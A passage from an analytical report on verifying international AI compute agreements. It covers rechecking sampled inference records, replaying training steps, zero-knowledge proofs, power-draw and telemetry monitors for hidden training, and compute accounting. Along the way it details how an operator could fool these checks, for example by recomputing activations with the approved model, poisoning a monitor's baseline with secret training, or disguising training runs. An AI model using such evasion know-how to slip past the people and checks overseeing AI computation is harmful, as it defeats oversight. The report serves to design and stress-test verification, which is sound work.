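3. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap has sent nothing else. It keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, which states what each group of hashes covers.
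4. Some weeks later the verifier picks hashes at random, including those for the contract summary, and sends the selection over a one-way link into an isolated evaluation room inside the data centre.
5. The operator feeds in the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the technical details needed for an exact rerun. Computers in the room hash the traffic again and compare the result with the hashes the verifier already holds.
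6. The computers run the request through the declared model, compare the output with the recorded summary, and check the work against the agreed rules, such as whether the model is on the approved list.
7. If the computers agree with each other, the room releases a verdict to both sides. When nothing is wrong, the verdict can be as short as the list of hashes the verifier asked about.

The room contains at least three sets of computers with different hardware and software, including one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. All the sets receive the same inputs, and no result leaves the room unless their outputs match. One rigged set can therefore block a result but can't change it.

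These computers need fast processors, but perhaps neither side has an AI chip it fully trusts. Cankaya proposes letting a small, simple computer supervise an untrusted GPU. The supervisor gives the GPU the inputs but withholds the recorded answer, so a compromised GPU can't copy the answer it is supposed to confirm.

A check can fail in several ways. If the operator can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it has failed outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have declared the wrong model, or there may have been a technical fault. If the sets of computers disagree with each other, nothing leaves the room and both sides investigate. Cankaya doesn't specify a procedure for investigations, which is a serious gap. A cheat could blame every mismatch on faulty equipment, and a verifier who treated every fault as cheating would soon wreck the agreement.

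The taps have an advantage over attestation because they are outside the servers. Their record also covers a prompt that approved software forwards to a different model elsewhere, which a launch measurement can miss. This assumes that the pod has no other way to communicate. Cankaya thinks hidden radio or power-line signals can realistically be kept below a few kilobits per second, which would make it hard to run much secret work on the servers. The evaluation room needs far stricter protection, since the verifier's own computers handle weights and customer data there and even a few leaked bits could matter. The room is small, possibly only three racks, so both sides can guard it closely.

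The design suits inference better than training. A pod can answer requests with little outside communication, but a large training run sends huge amounts of data between thousands of chips. To check training, the verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one pod or tap the cluster's much faster internal links, probably by sampling the traffic.

### How many records to check

If a fraction f of the records is false, a record drawn at random is true with probability 1 − f. The chance that n independent draws are all true is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of drawing at least one false record is

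P = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>.

If 0.1 per cent of the records are false and the verifier checks 3,000 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 95 per cent. In general, a 95 per cent chance takes about 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of records that are false.

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so a larger data centre doesn't need more checks. Cankaya assumes that a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers about 17 billion requests a day. At that rate, the 10,000 GPUs in Singapore would answer 850 million, and the verifier would check about one in 280,000.

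The same arithmetic shows how much cheating can go undetected. In Singapore, 0.1 per cent means 850,000 requests a day. An operator who sent that many to a forbidden model would escape detection on 5 per cent of days, but would escape two days in a row only 0.25 per cent of the time. If the operator sent only 8,500 a day, the verifier would have a 3 per cent chance of finding one of them on any given day and a 93 per cent chance over a 90-day quarter. That delay may be acceptable if the rule concerns a cheaper model sold as a better one, but probably not if 8,500 requests are enough to plan an attack.

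The formula also counts records, although the amount of computation is usually what matters. A one-line question and an AI agent's eight-hour job could each be one record, so an operator could pack its forbidden work into a few very long records. To counter this, the verifier can choose records with probability proportional to their length or, as Cankaya suggests, check individual forward passes.

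These calculations assume that the verifier always recognises a false record when rechecking it. If the rerun exposes a false record only with probability d, the chance of catching at least one becomes 1 − (1 − fd)<sup>n</sup>. When d is one half and 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,000 checks give a 78 per cent chance of detection, and the verifier needs about 6,000 to restore it to 95 per cent. Rechecking also cannot find work that never entered the records, so the verifier needs compute accounting to detect it.

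### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits each long sum among many small units that work at the same time. The order in which it combines their results depends on the type of GPU, the software and the batch size (the number of requests it processes together).

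These differences start in the last digits but can change a language model's output. The model scores every possible next token, and when two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one it picks, and everything after that may be different too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model was given the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always picked the highest-scoring token.

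Because honest runs can differ, a verifier who required identical text would keep accusing honest operators, while one who accepted any plausible text could miss a switched model. Researchers have tried measuring how much honest runs differ and accepting that much variation, and they have also tried removing the differences.

### Allowing for small differences

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to an answer. Storing all of them would take too much space, so once every 32 tokens the operator keeps only the 128 largest values from the model's last layer, packed into 258 bytes. Large values are the least affected by rounding. The verifier later runs the declared model over the finished text and compares its own values with the stored ones. Checking the text is much faster than generating it because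 the GPU can process all the tokens at once.

In tests by Ong and colleagues, when the same model ran on different GPUs or with different software, at most 28 of the 128 values differed in their exponent, the part that sets a number's rough size. A secretly altered prompt changed at least 67, and a different model at least 125. With a threshold of 38, there were no false alarms and no misses. The researchers are less confident about detecting a model run at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision, where the margin was small, and about detecting slight fine-tuning.

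The method has also had some use outside the laboratory. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with the help of inference computers that the organisers did not control. Validators checked the computers' outputs with TOPLOC, paying for valid work and penalising invalid work. The computers' owners didn't know which outputs would be checked, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

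But activations have a weakness that matters more to a regulator than to a customer. The operator could let a forbidden model write the answer, then run the approved model over the finished text and store the activations from that second run, which would match perfectly when rechecked. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a company trying to save money gains little from this, because it still has to run the approved model. A company hiding a forbidden model might accept the extra cost.

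Their own main method, Token-DiFR, checks how the model chose each token. Models usually choose with some randomness, and a computer generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the verifier uses the same seed, the choice is almost fixed. For each possible token i, the verifier computes

z<sub>i</sub> = ℓ<sub>i</sub> + T × g<sub>i</sub>,

where ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the model's score for the token, g<sub>i</sub> is the random number from the seed, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the randomness counts. The model should pick the token with the highest z. The verifier subtracts the z of the recorded token from that maximum. The result is zero if the two tokens match, which happens more than 98 per cent of the time in honest runs, and it grows as the recorded token becomes harder to explain by rounding. Text from another model should produce many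 large gaps. The two sides need to fix the seed in advance, or an operator could try many seeds for a short answer until one fitted.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models, using about a million tokens for each setup, and set the detector so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest samples. It separated a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect when only the model's working memory had been compressed to 8 bits. For one model, the basic score could not reliably detect the smallest changes, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, when honest runs came from a mixture of GPU types. It could reliably detect them when the verifier used the same setup as the operator.

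If each of the 3,000 checks has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the verifier should expect about 30 false alarms and only three records that are actually false. An alarm would then justify a stricter rerun but not an accusation. Detecting the subtlest changes also takes more tokens than most single answers contain, so the verifier has to pool several answers. Pooling works if the operator changed every answer, but not if it changed one in a thousand. The rule in the running example concerns serving a different model, which is probably much easier to detect than a slightly compressed one.

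### Reproducing every digit

If a rerun could match the original exactly, rounding would cause no false alarms, and the verifier would not have to ignore small differences that a cheating operator might exploit, for example by hiding messages in them.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a software library that makes every GPU add numbers in the same order, so that different hardware gives identical results. The fixed order means the GPU can do less work in parallel. On an A100, inference took 58 per cent longer for a Llama model with one billion parameters and 98 per cent longer for one with eight billion. The 2025 version also ran on only one GPU at a time, at a higher precision than companies normally use. By comparison, Nvidia's confidential mode had an overhead of about 4 per cent.

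In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) argues that most operators don't need to slow down to make their work verifiable. Cankaya ran several models repeatedly on unmodified software and got results that were identical to the last bit as long as the conditions were the same. To recreate those conditions, the verifier has to know the type of GPU, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator split the model across GPUs, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so in the simplest case the operator logs one extra whole number for each forward pass.

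The one exception was programs that let the GPU's units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, because nobody can reconstruct that order afterwards. Cankaya found this only in some models compressed to whole-number formats, including Kimi-K2-Thinking. An agreement could require operators to avoid such programs.

The verifier can recheck the work without the same GPU by using a program Cankaya wrote, which imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. In one test on an attention block, a component of language models, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values without an error. So far it has covered one small Qwen model and four types of Nvidia GPU. It can't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Most frontier models are of this type, but Cankaya expects that adding support for them will be straightforward.

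Exact reruns could also reveal work that the operator left out of its log. If the operator secretly ran an extra request alongside the declared ones, the larger batch could change the rounding in the declared answers. But this signal is unreliable. Cankaya found that neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results, and that for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size no longer affected the processing of the prompt, though it still affected the generation of the answer.

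Rechecking takes little computation because the sample is small. Cankaya calculates that rerunning 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take 3.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, about a day's work for three server processors. Imitating the GPU's rounding would take at least ten times as much computation, so the verifier might need 30 processors.

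The detection rate behind this estimate is too optimistic, though. The sample consists of 50 batches of 64 requests, which Cankaya treats as 3,200 separate draws, giving a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator that cheats on 0.1 per cent of requests. If the operator kept its forbidden requests together in their own batches, the sample would amount to only 50 draws, and the chance would fall to about 5 per cent. Taking one request from each of 3,200 batches should fix this with a similar amount of computation, because in Cankaya's tests the content of the other requests in a batch never affected an answer's digits, although their number could.

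### Rerunning parts of a training run

Training adjusts a model's weights over many steps, each of which processes some data and builds on the step before. A verifier can't check the final model by training another one from scratch, because two honest runs of the same procedure reach different and equally valid weights if they start from different random numbers (*SciCheck*, 2026). But if the operator has committed to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and to the data that came next, the verifier can rerun a few steps from there and expect the same result apart from rounding. The full record of checkpoints, data and settings is called a training transcript.

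Arun and colleagues describe two earlier proposals that shaped this approach. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues published in 2021, the verifier reruns the segments where the weights changed most, assuming that honest training changes them in small steps. In proof-of-training-data, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud have the verifier test whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the data the operator claims to have just used. Arun and colleagues think neither has rigorous guarantees and both may suit only low-value work. They were promoting an alternative, but they also cite practical attacks from Fang and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.

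A fixed selection rule is risky because an operator can plan around it. Suppose an operator trains a model on forbidden data and then writes a false transcript that leads to the same weights. At some point, the false transcript has to connect to the real weights. If it does so in one large jump, proof-of-learning will detect it. An operator who knows the rule will try to spread the jump over many small changes and keep the largest changes genuine.

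Choosing segments purely at random, by contrast, can easily miss a single false one. If a transcript has 1,000 segments and one contains a false join, a verifier who reruns 30 of them has only a 3 per cent chance of finding it. A single false record rarely matters for inference, but in training it can misrepresent where the whole model came from. A verifier should therefore rerun both the suspicious segments and some random ones, and for an important model may have to rerun a large share of the training.

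*ReplayAudit* (2026) tested this kind of targeting on fine-tuning. The company training the model seals a record of its error and the size of each update, and the auditor uses these signals to choose which intervals to rerun. Targeting helps most against a cheat who hasn't learned to fake the signals. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it cut the median audit time by 49 and 67 per cent when the cheat had altered the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move in each step. It made the audit 38 per cent longer when the cheat skipped updates in a way that the signals didn't flag.

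Other recent work has made training easier to check. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional reruns, and report little extra work for the developer on models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their method can also check whether a run included or excluded particular data, which would help enforce a ban on certain data. *OPEN-1B* (2026) makes every operation in a pretraining run exactly repeatable, using a later version of RepOps. The developers released a checkpoint every 100 steps, and anyone can rerun any step on an ordinary computer. The main calculations ran several times slower than in standard software, which would be very expensive for a frontier developer. The project shows that outsiders can check a run, but because the developers published all their data and code, it doesn't show that outsiders can do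 so confidentially.

The largest model in any of these tests is a 7-billion-parameter prototype in *ReplayAudit*. Cankaya's low-overhead exact reruns don't yet extend to training, because some training programs use the same unordered additions that caused problems in compressed models. Ordered versions exist, and Cankaya notes that frontier developers already prefer them for stability, so this may be easier to fix than the problem of scale.

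Arun and colleagues also offer a way to settle disputes about a long training run. Two parties run the same training job. If they end up with different weights, they compare hashes of their checkpoints to find the first interval where they diverged, rerun that interval with more frequent checkpoints, and repeat until they reach a single step. They then compare hashes within that step to find the first operation on which they disagree. A referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoints in each round, the parties rerun less than 6 per cent of the job.

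If at least one party is honest, the referee will accept the right result. But two parties must do the whole job, and both see the data and the model. A company would be unlikely to give these to a competitor. The procedure could be more useful inside Cankaya's evaluation room, where several sets of computers already repeat the same work and both sides need to know which set went wrong.

### Proving the work without rerunning it

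A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for the evaluation room. The operator would run the selected request again in a special form that produces a proof, and the verifier would check the proof without receiving the prompt, the answer or the weights. In general, such a proof shows that the prover knows some secret w for which

C(x, w) = y,

where C is a public calculation and x and y are public values. Here C is the model's forward pass together with the hashing, and w contains the weights, prompt, answer and nonces. The public values are the commitments the verifier already holds. A valid proof shows that the committed model, given the committed prompt, produces the committed answer.

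C also has to include the choice of each token. Otherwise the operator could prove that the approved model had processed a text that another model wrote, which is the same loophole that affects activations. In the standard systems, the verifier still learns the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, because the architecture is part of C. Cankaya cites newer work that hides the architecture and reveals only the model's approximate size, but so far only for image-recognition networks.

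The main obstacle is time. The results below come from several research systems, including ZKML, which runs on ordinary processors, and zkLLM, which runs on GPUs.

| What the prover proved | Time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| One inference, 81 million parameters (ZKML) | About an hour on 128 processor cores | Cankaya |
| One forward pass, 125 million parameters | More than a minute | Arun and colleagues |
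| One token, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters | 44 minutes | Karvonen and colleagues |
| One forward pass on 2,048 tokens, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters (zkLLM) | 13 minutes on one A100 | Cankaya |
| One training step of a small network | About 15 minutes | Arun and colleagues |

These figures date from 2025 or earlier, and they depend on the proof system as much as on the size of the model. For the 13-billion-parameter model, an ordinary forward pass on 2,048 tokens takes about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations. A GPU that sustains 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second would finish in half a second, so the proof takes about 1,500 times as long. Arun and colleagues put the general overhead higher, at 10,000 times or more. Proving a training run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years if each step took 15 minutes to prove.

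The sources disagree about how long zkLLM would take to prove a real answer. Karvonen and colleagues and Ong and colleagues apply the 13 minutes to every new token, so a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. Cankaya applies the 13 minutes to a single pass over 2,048 tokens. Cankaya's reading seems the better one for this purpose, because a prover who already has the finished text can process it in one pass, as the other checking methods do. The difference matters because at 13 minutes per request, an operator could prove a sample of answers, though nobody could prove every one.

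One GPU could produce about 108 such proofs a day, so 3,000 proofs would take 28 of the 10,000 GPUs in Singapore. With the 6,000-token average request that Cankaya uses elsewhere, they would take about 80 if proving time grows in proportion to length. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long, based on how zkLLM's times grew with model size. The proofs would then take roughly 280 to 800 GPUs, or 3 to 8 per cent of the data centre. This is similar to the overhead of Nvidia's confidential mode, or up to twice as much, but nobody has shown that the trend in proving times continues for models far above 13 billion parameters.

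Rounding is a problem here too. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so they prove a close approximation of the model's computation. Converting the 13-billion-parameter Llama model changed its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, only from 6.520 to 6.528. But the converted model's numbers won't exactly match the GPU's, so the proof would have to either allow a tolerance, as Token-DiFR does, or imitate the GPU's rounding. Cankaya regards imitating the rounding as an open problem, and it would make the proofs even slower.

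Cankaya therefore treats the evaluation room as the main plan and zero-knowledge proofs as a replacement if they improve enough. A survey Cankaya cites suggests that better hardware could make proving 10 to 100 times faster, though zkLLM already runs on a GPU and so may already include part of that gain. A tenfold speedup would probably be enough to make proofs attractive for checking a sample of inference requests, because the operator would no longer have to let the verifier's computers handle its weights. Proofs of training would need a much larger speedup, because a single false step can matter and the verifier may want proof of every step.

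## Reading power draw and telemetry instead of the workload

Rechecking relies on the operator's records, so it can't find work that the operator left out. But a GPU draws current whether or not anyone logs the job, and the pattern of that current varies with the kind of work. A verifier who measures it can judge whether a GPU is training a model, serving one or sitting idle, without seeing code, weights or prompts. In April 2026 Ansari could find no published study of how often other work is mistaken for training in power measurements. Later studies give the first error rates.

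### Why training leaves a different trace

Inference uses only the forward pass. A training step adds a backward pass, in which the GPU works out how to change each weight, and an optimizer update, in which it makes the changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training takes roughly three times as much computation per token. Gargiulo and Kulp found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the optimizer update is the clearest sign of training. It moves a lot of data through memory but does little arithmetic, so the current dips briefly.

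Inference has two phases. The model first reads the prompt (prefill), and the GPU processes all the tokens at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. The model then writes the answer one token at a time (decode), and the GPU spends much of this phase waiting for memory. A busy service constantly adds new requests and finishes old ones, so its power draw has no steady rhythm. An idle GPU draws much less current.

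Training is easier to recognise in a large cluster, because the GPUs all compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), this cycle repeats about once per second, and power falls by roughly 30 per cent during the exchange. When the power draw of N GPUs rises and falls together, the total swing is N times that of one GPU. Unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out, so their total grows only as √N. With 10,000 GPUs, the swing from training is 10,000 times that of one GPU, while the unrelated fluctuations are only about 100 times as large.

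The exchange also causes regular bursts of traffic between GPUs. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this traffic stays on the data centre's internal network, where outsiders can't see it. They add that a facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and looks much like any other large electricity user from outside. The verifier therefore needs a sensor at the site, or readings from the GPUs themselves.

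### Turning a trace into a verdict

Software cuts the trace into short windows and reduces each one to a list of numbers, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band or how strongly the pattern repeats. A classifier then turns these numbers into a score. A common choice is a random forest, a set of several hundred decision trees that researchers build from recordings they have labelled as training, inference or other work. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers and votes for one of these categories. The score is the share of trees that vote for training, and the verifier decides how high it must be to raise an alarm.

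Gargiulo and Kulp apply this method to electric current, which they measure with a probe clamped around a GPU's power cables. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari apply it to nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also used a current probe but trained its software only on recordings of declared work, so the verifier doesn't have to guess how a cheat would disguise training. The software, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits these recordings at random. A window that looks unlike the declared work is separated from the rest after only a few splits and gets a high score. However, an alarm shows only that the work looks undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time during non-AI work.

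| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Nine GPU readings, once a second | Supply current, about 10 million times a second | Supply current, about 200,000 times a second |
| Hardware | Nine types of Nvidia GPU, up to eight at once | One H200 | One H200 |
| Sample | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of 5 seconds | 62 runs, 23.4 hours |
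| Main result | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% false positives | 97% accuracy on models the classifier had not seen | At least 99.9% of prohibited windows flagged |
| Hardest disguise, if new to the classifier | 43% detected | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | At least 99.9% detected, but no disguise adapted to the detector |

Kimpson's higher detection rate doesn't show that the method is better than the others. Kimpson tested only one small model, with 168 million parameters, and left out the type of disguise that worked best in the other two studies. Gargiulo and Kulp covered 17 larger models, but their inference recordings include only prefill, while a real service also spends time generating answers.

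Kimpson also ran the detector continuously for a day, as a regulator would. It raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked unusual. Kimpson had hidden 192 training episodes, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, in ordinary serving. The recording cut four short, and the detector caught all of the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the training began, probably because of the previous episode, and Kimpson counted these as detections.

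A classifier built in one laboratory may not work well in another. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings and tested them on the new recordings. The version built with examples of disguised training detected all three training runs that shared a GPU with inference, but it also labelled every window of declared prefill as training. The version without those examples flagged only 2.4 per cent of prefill, but missed one of the three runs completely. Differences in equipment may explain part of this, since Kimpson couldn't fully reproduce the original accuracy either. Even so, a regulator who installed the first version in Singapore would wrongly accuse the operator of training whenever customers sent long prompts.

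The choice of signal also affects whom the regulator has to trust. The operator's software reads the GPU's counters, so a dishonest operator could send old readings from an innocent job. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results depend on tamper-proof counters, a signed connection and attested monitoring software. These requirements bring back the problem of stolen keys. A current probe owned by the verifier avoids that problem, but someone has to install and guard one for every GPU.

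### False alarms across 10,000 GPUs

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Suppose that every GPU in Singapore had a monitor with the same false-alarm rate, and that the alarms were independent. The regulator would receive

10,000 × 24 / 8.8 ≈ 27,000 false alarms a day.

A rate estimated from a single alarm is very uncertain, however. If alarms follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average number in 8.8 hours is 0.025 to 5.57. For the whole data centre, that means between about 700 and 150,000 false alarms a day, and even 700 would be a lot to investigate.

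The estimate is weaker still for a busy data centre, because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and the alarm came during idle time. Kimpson tested less than half an hour of serving. That produced no alarms, but the result is compatible with up to 6.3 an hour on each GPU, or 1.5 million a day in Singapore. The true figure is probably much lower, since the only serving windows the monitor flagged were the first in each run. To be 95 per cent confident of fewer than ten false alarms a day across the building, the regulator would need about 72,000 GPU-hours of declared work without a false alarm. A hundred GPUs could provide that in a month.

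Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has a similar problem, since it wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of 30-second windows. If 100 of the 10,000 GPUs were secretly used for training and the rest for serving, it would flag about 99 of the 100 and about 303 of the others. Three-quarters of the flags would be false, even though the classifier's accuracy was 98.2 per cent.

A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but Kimpson's data leave little room to raise it. The threshold was 0.629, and the hidden run that most resembled declared work had scores as low as 0.658. A few windows of honest serving scored above 0.658. Requiring a larger number of unusual windows before raising an alarm seems safer. When Kimpson required five out of five windows to be unusual, the monitor still found all 188 episodes. But it raised so few false alarms under any rule that the test can't show how much a stricter requirement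 would help.

Comparing neighbouring GPUs could make a much bigger difference, because a large training run uses many GPUs at once. At 27,000 false alarms a day, each GPU has about a 0.19 per cent chance of raising one in a given minute. If the regulator acted only when at least two of the eight GPUs in a server raised an alarm in the same minute, false alarms would fall to about 180 a day. Requiring at least three would reduce them to less than one a day. These figures are optimistic, because the GPUs in a server share customers, software and cooling, so an unusual burst of requests could set off several together. A small job using only one or two GPUs per server would also escape the three-GPU rule.

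A verifier can also compare different signals. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a metered plug and compared the reading with the power its GPU reported. The difference was 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts for some kinds of disguised training, because the disguise kept the main processor busy. To evade this check, an operator would have to make both readings look innocent at once.

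### One meter for the whole building

Kimpson and colleagues propose putting one meter on the building's power supply to avoid thousands of separate alarms. Their software looks for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of training and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. In simulations, the software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

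A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1 per cent rate would still mean almost three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from successive windows. For each one they calculate p, the share of training-free windows that look at least as much like training, and convert it to

e = 1 / (2√p).

The method multiplies the values of e together and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A typical innocent window, with p = 0.5, gives e = 0.7 and lowers the product. A window with p = 0.01 gives e = 5, and five of those in a row give 3,125, enough for an alarm. The design limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.1 per cent, however long the verifier watches. Simulations of 2,000 days without a main training run produced three false alarms, which is consistent with that limit. After a day, the method had caught 87 per cent of the runs that used the strongest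 disguise. In a small training experiment, that disguise required 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result.

These rates would be good enough for a regulator, but they come from a computer model of a data centre. The researchers built the inference half of the model themselves and have not checked it against real measurements. Other regular work, such as processing a large batch of documents, could produce a similar rhythm. Batteries or other equipment that smooths the load could hide the rhythm, and operators may install them anyway to protect the grid. The verifier would then need a meter between that equipment and the GPUs. Kimpson and colleagues tested training shares only down to a fifth of the AI load, or about 2,000 of the GPUs in Singapore. They did not test whether one meter could detect a forbidden run on 100 GPUs.

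Recognising training also doesn't show how much of it took place, which a verifier must know to enforce a FLOP limit. The energy needed for one operation varies with the number format and even with the values the GPU multiplies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports tests on A100s in which, at worst, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. It is an upper bound, but in one test a cheating run hid work worth 0.41 of capacity while drawing the same total energy as an honest run. Rerunning the declared work could lower the bound to 0.34 if the verifier also knew the GPU's clock speed, which nobody yet has a deployable way to check. An on-chip meter that counted operations would remove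 the need to estimate them from energy.

### How a baseline can fail silently

Kimpson's method depends on a reference recording of declared work, which the verifier makes while the operator controls the GPU. The software uses one part of the recording to model declared work and a separate part to set the threshold at the score that only 5 per cent of windows exceed.

If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier records the part of the data that sets the threshold, the training windows get high scores because they look unlike declared work. Once they make up more than 5 per cent of that recording, the highest-scoring 5 per cent of windows are mostly training, so the threshold rises to the level of the training scores. When Kimpson added 18 training windows to 340 windows of declared work, or 90 seconds of training in about half an hour, detection of the best-hidden run fell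 from 100 per cent to zero. The higher threshold also means fewer alarms on declared work, so the regulator might think the monitor was working well.

Training in the other part of the recording causes the same kind of failure, because the software then treats training as normal. When training made up 7 per cent of that part, the monitor flagged no part of a separate training run that updated all of a model's weights.

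An honest mistake can also stop the monitor from detecting hidden episodes. Kimpson left prefill and idle time out of the training data but kept idle time in the data used to set the alarm threshold. Idle time was so different from the training data that it raised the threshold, and the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and gave no false alarms. When idle time was missing from both sets of data, the failure was obvious because the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the GPU was idle.

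The verifier can test for a silent failure by running some training and checking that the monitor flags it. This would catch the honest mistake, where the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of known training. But it wouldn't catch the effect of the 90 seconds of secret training, after which the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training and missed only well-hidden training. The test therefore has to include training disguised as declared work as closely as a cheat could manage.

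Ideally, the verifier would confirm that the operator isn't training during the baseline recording. The monitor can't check this until it has a trustworthy baseline, so the verifier needs separate evidence, perhaps from rechecking the recorded work in much more detail than usual. That seems manageable for half an hour of work, but one recording session probably isn't enough. In an exploratory test, a baseline from about four minutes of serving flagged 29 per cent of serving on other days. New models and major software changes would probably require new recordings too. A data centre that serves one approved model is an easy case, whereas a cloud company with thousands of customers can't record every kind of work in advance.

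### What the trace itself can leak

Detailed measurements can reveal much more than whether a GPU is training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham cite studies that recovered a model's architecture and settings from a GPU's magnetic field, and others that did so from power readings available to ordinary software. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered weights. They also cite work that reconstructed users' text from which parts of a mixture-of-experts model were active.

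The nine readings contain no weights, data or code, so Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving. But they did not test what a skilled observer could infer from the readings. An AI company would have good reason to ask for such a test before sending a continuous record to a regulator, especially if a rival government might obtain it.

Measuring less often should reduce the leak. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut their sampling rate from almost 10 million readings a second to 38,000, accuracy fell only from 96.6 to 94.6 per cent. The building meter needs just two readings a second. Those readings would still show when a training run starts and how long each step takes, which depends partly on the size of the model and the batch.

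The raw trace could also stay in the building, where a sealed computer would analyse it and release only the verdict, much as Cankaya's evaluation room does with prompts and weights. This protects the operator until the monitor raises an alarm. The regulator will then want to see the trace that triggered it, so the two sides need to agree in advance on who may examine it.

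## Accounting for work that was not declared

Every report from the data centre in Singapore could be true while some of its GPUs do forbidden work. Gloria Z points out that an attestation covers one virtual machine, and that the hypervisor could start a second one with a different model and no monitoring. The hardware isolates the two machines from each other, so the first one's report stays accurate. If the first machine holds all of the server's GPUs, as Nvidia's container software requires, the operator would have to shut it down temporarily to use them for something else. The operator wouldn't need a second virtual machine to hide work on a chip it never registered, because nobody would request a report from that chip.

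More true reports won't settle the matter. The regulator has to establish that the declared work left no room for anything else.

### How small the hidden part can be

If the operator hides one per cent of its GPUs, those 100 chips perform 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second at top speed, and they reach the strict threshold in MIRI's draft treaty after

10<sup>24</sup> / 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days.

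At 40 per cent of top speed, GPUs set aside for the work would need 289 days. The operator could instead get the same total by running every GPU in the building for about 14 minutes a day.

A hundred GPUs are enough whatever the size of the fleet, so in a fleet of 200,000 the hidden share would be only 0.05 per cent. Over a full year, 32 GPUs at top speed could reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. It therefore makes little sense to accept a declaration because it covers 99 per cent of capacity, or any other fixed share. The regulator should count the unexplained part in operations and keep a running total across quarters.

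The precision needed depends on the limit. All 10,000 GPUs would need 116 days at top speed to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so under a limit that high, an unexplained 3 per cent at this one site would matter little.

### The balance

Compute accounting treats a data centre's capacity like a budget. In its simplest form,

R = C − D − I,

where C is the capacity, D is the declared work that the verifier has checked, I is idle time and R is the remainder. Hidden work can be at most R plus the measurement error. Petrie and colleagues explain that a balance of this kind lets a developer prove a negative. If none of the declared jobs contributed to a forbidden training run, and together they use up the whole capacity, then no forbidden run took place on those chips. A company that runs only scientific simulations could show in the same way that it did no AI work that month.

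Capacity is easiest to count in GPU-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on the power supply to each server, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to protect them. The declared work is harder to count, because it comes as a number of operations and a GPU's speed varies enormously. Depending on the job and the software, a chip may use less than 1 per cent of its theoretical speed or around 90 per cent. One of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe converts operations into hours with an assumed efficiency u:

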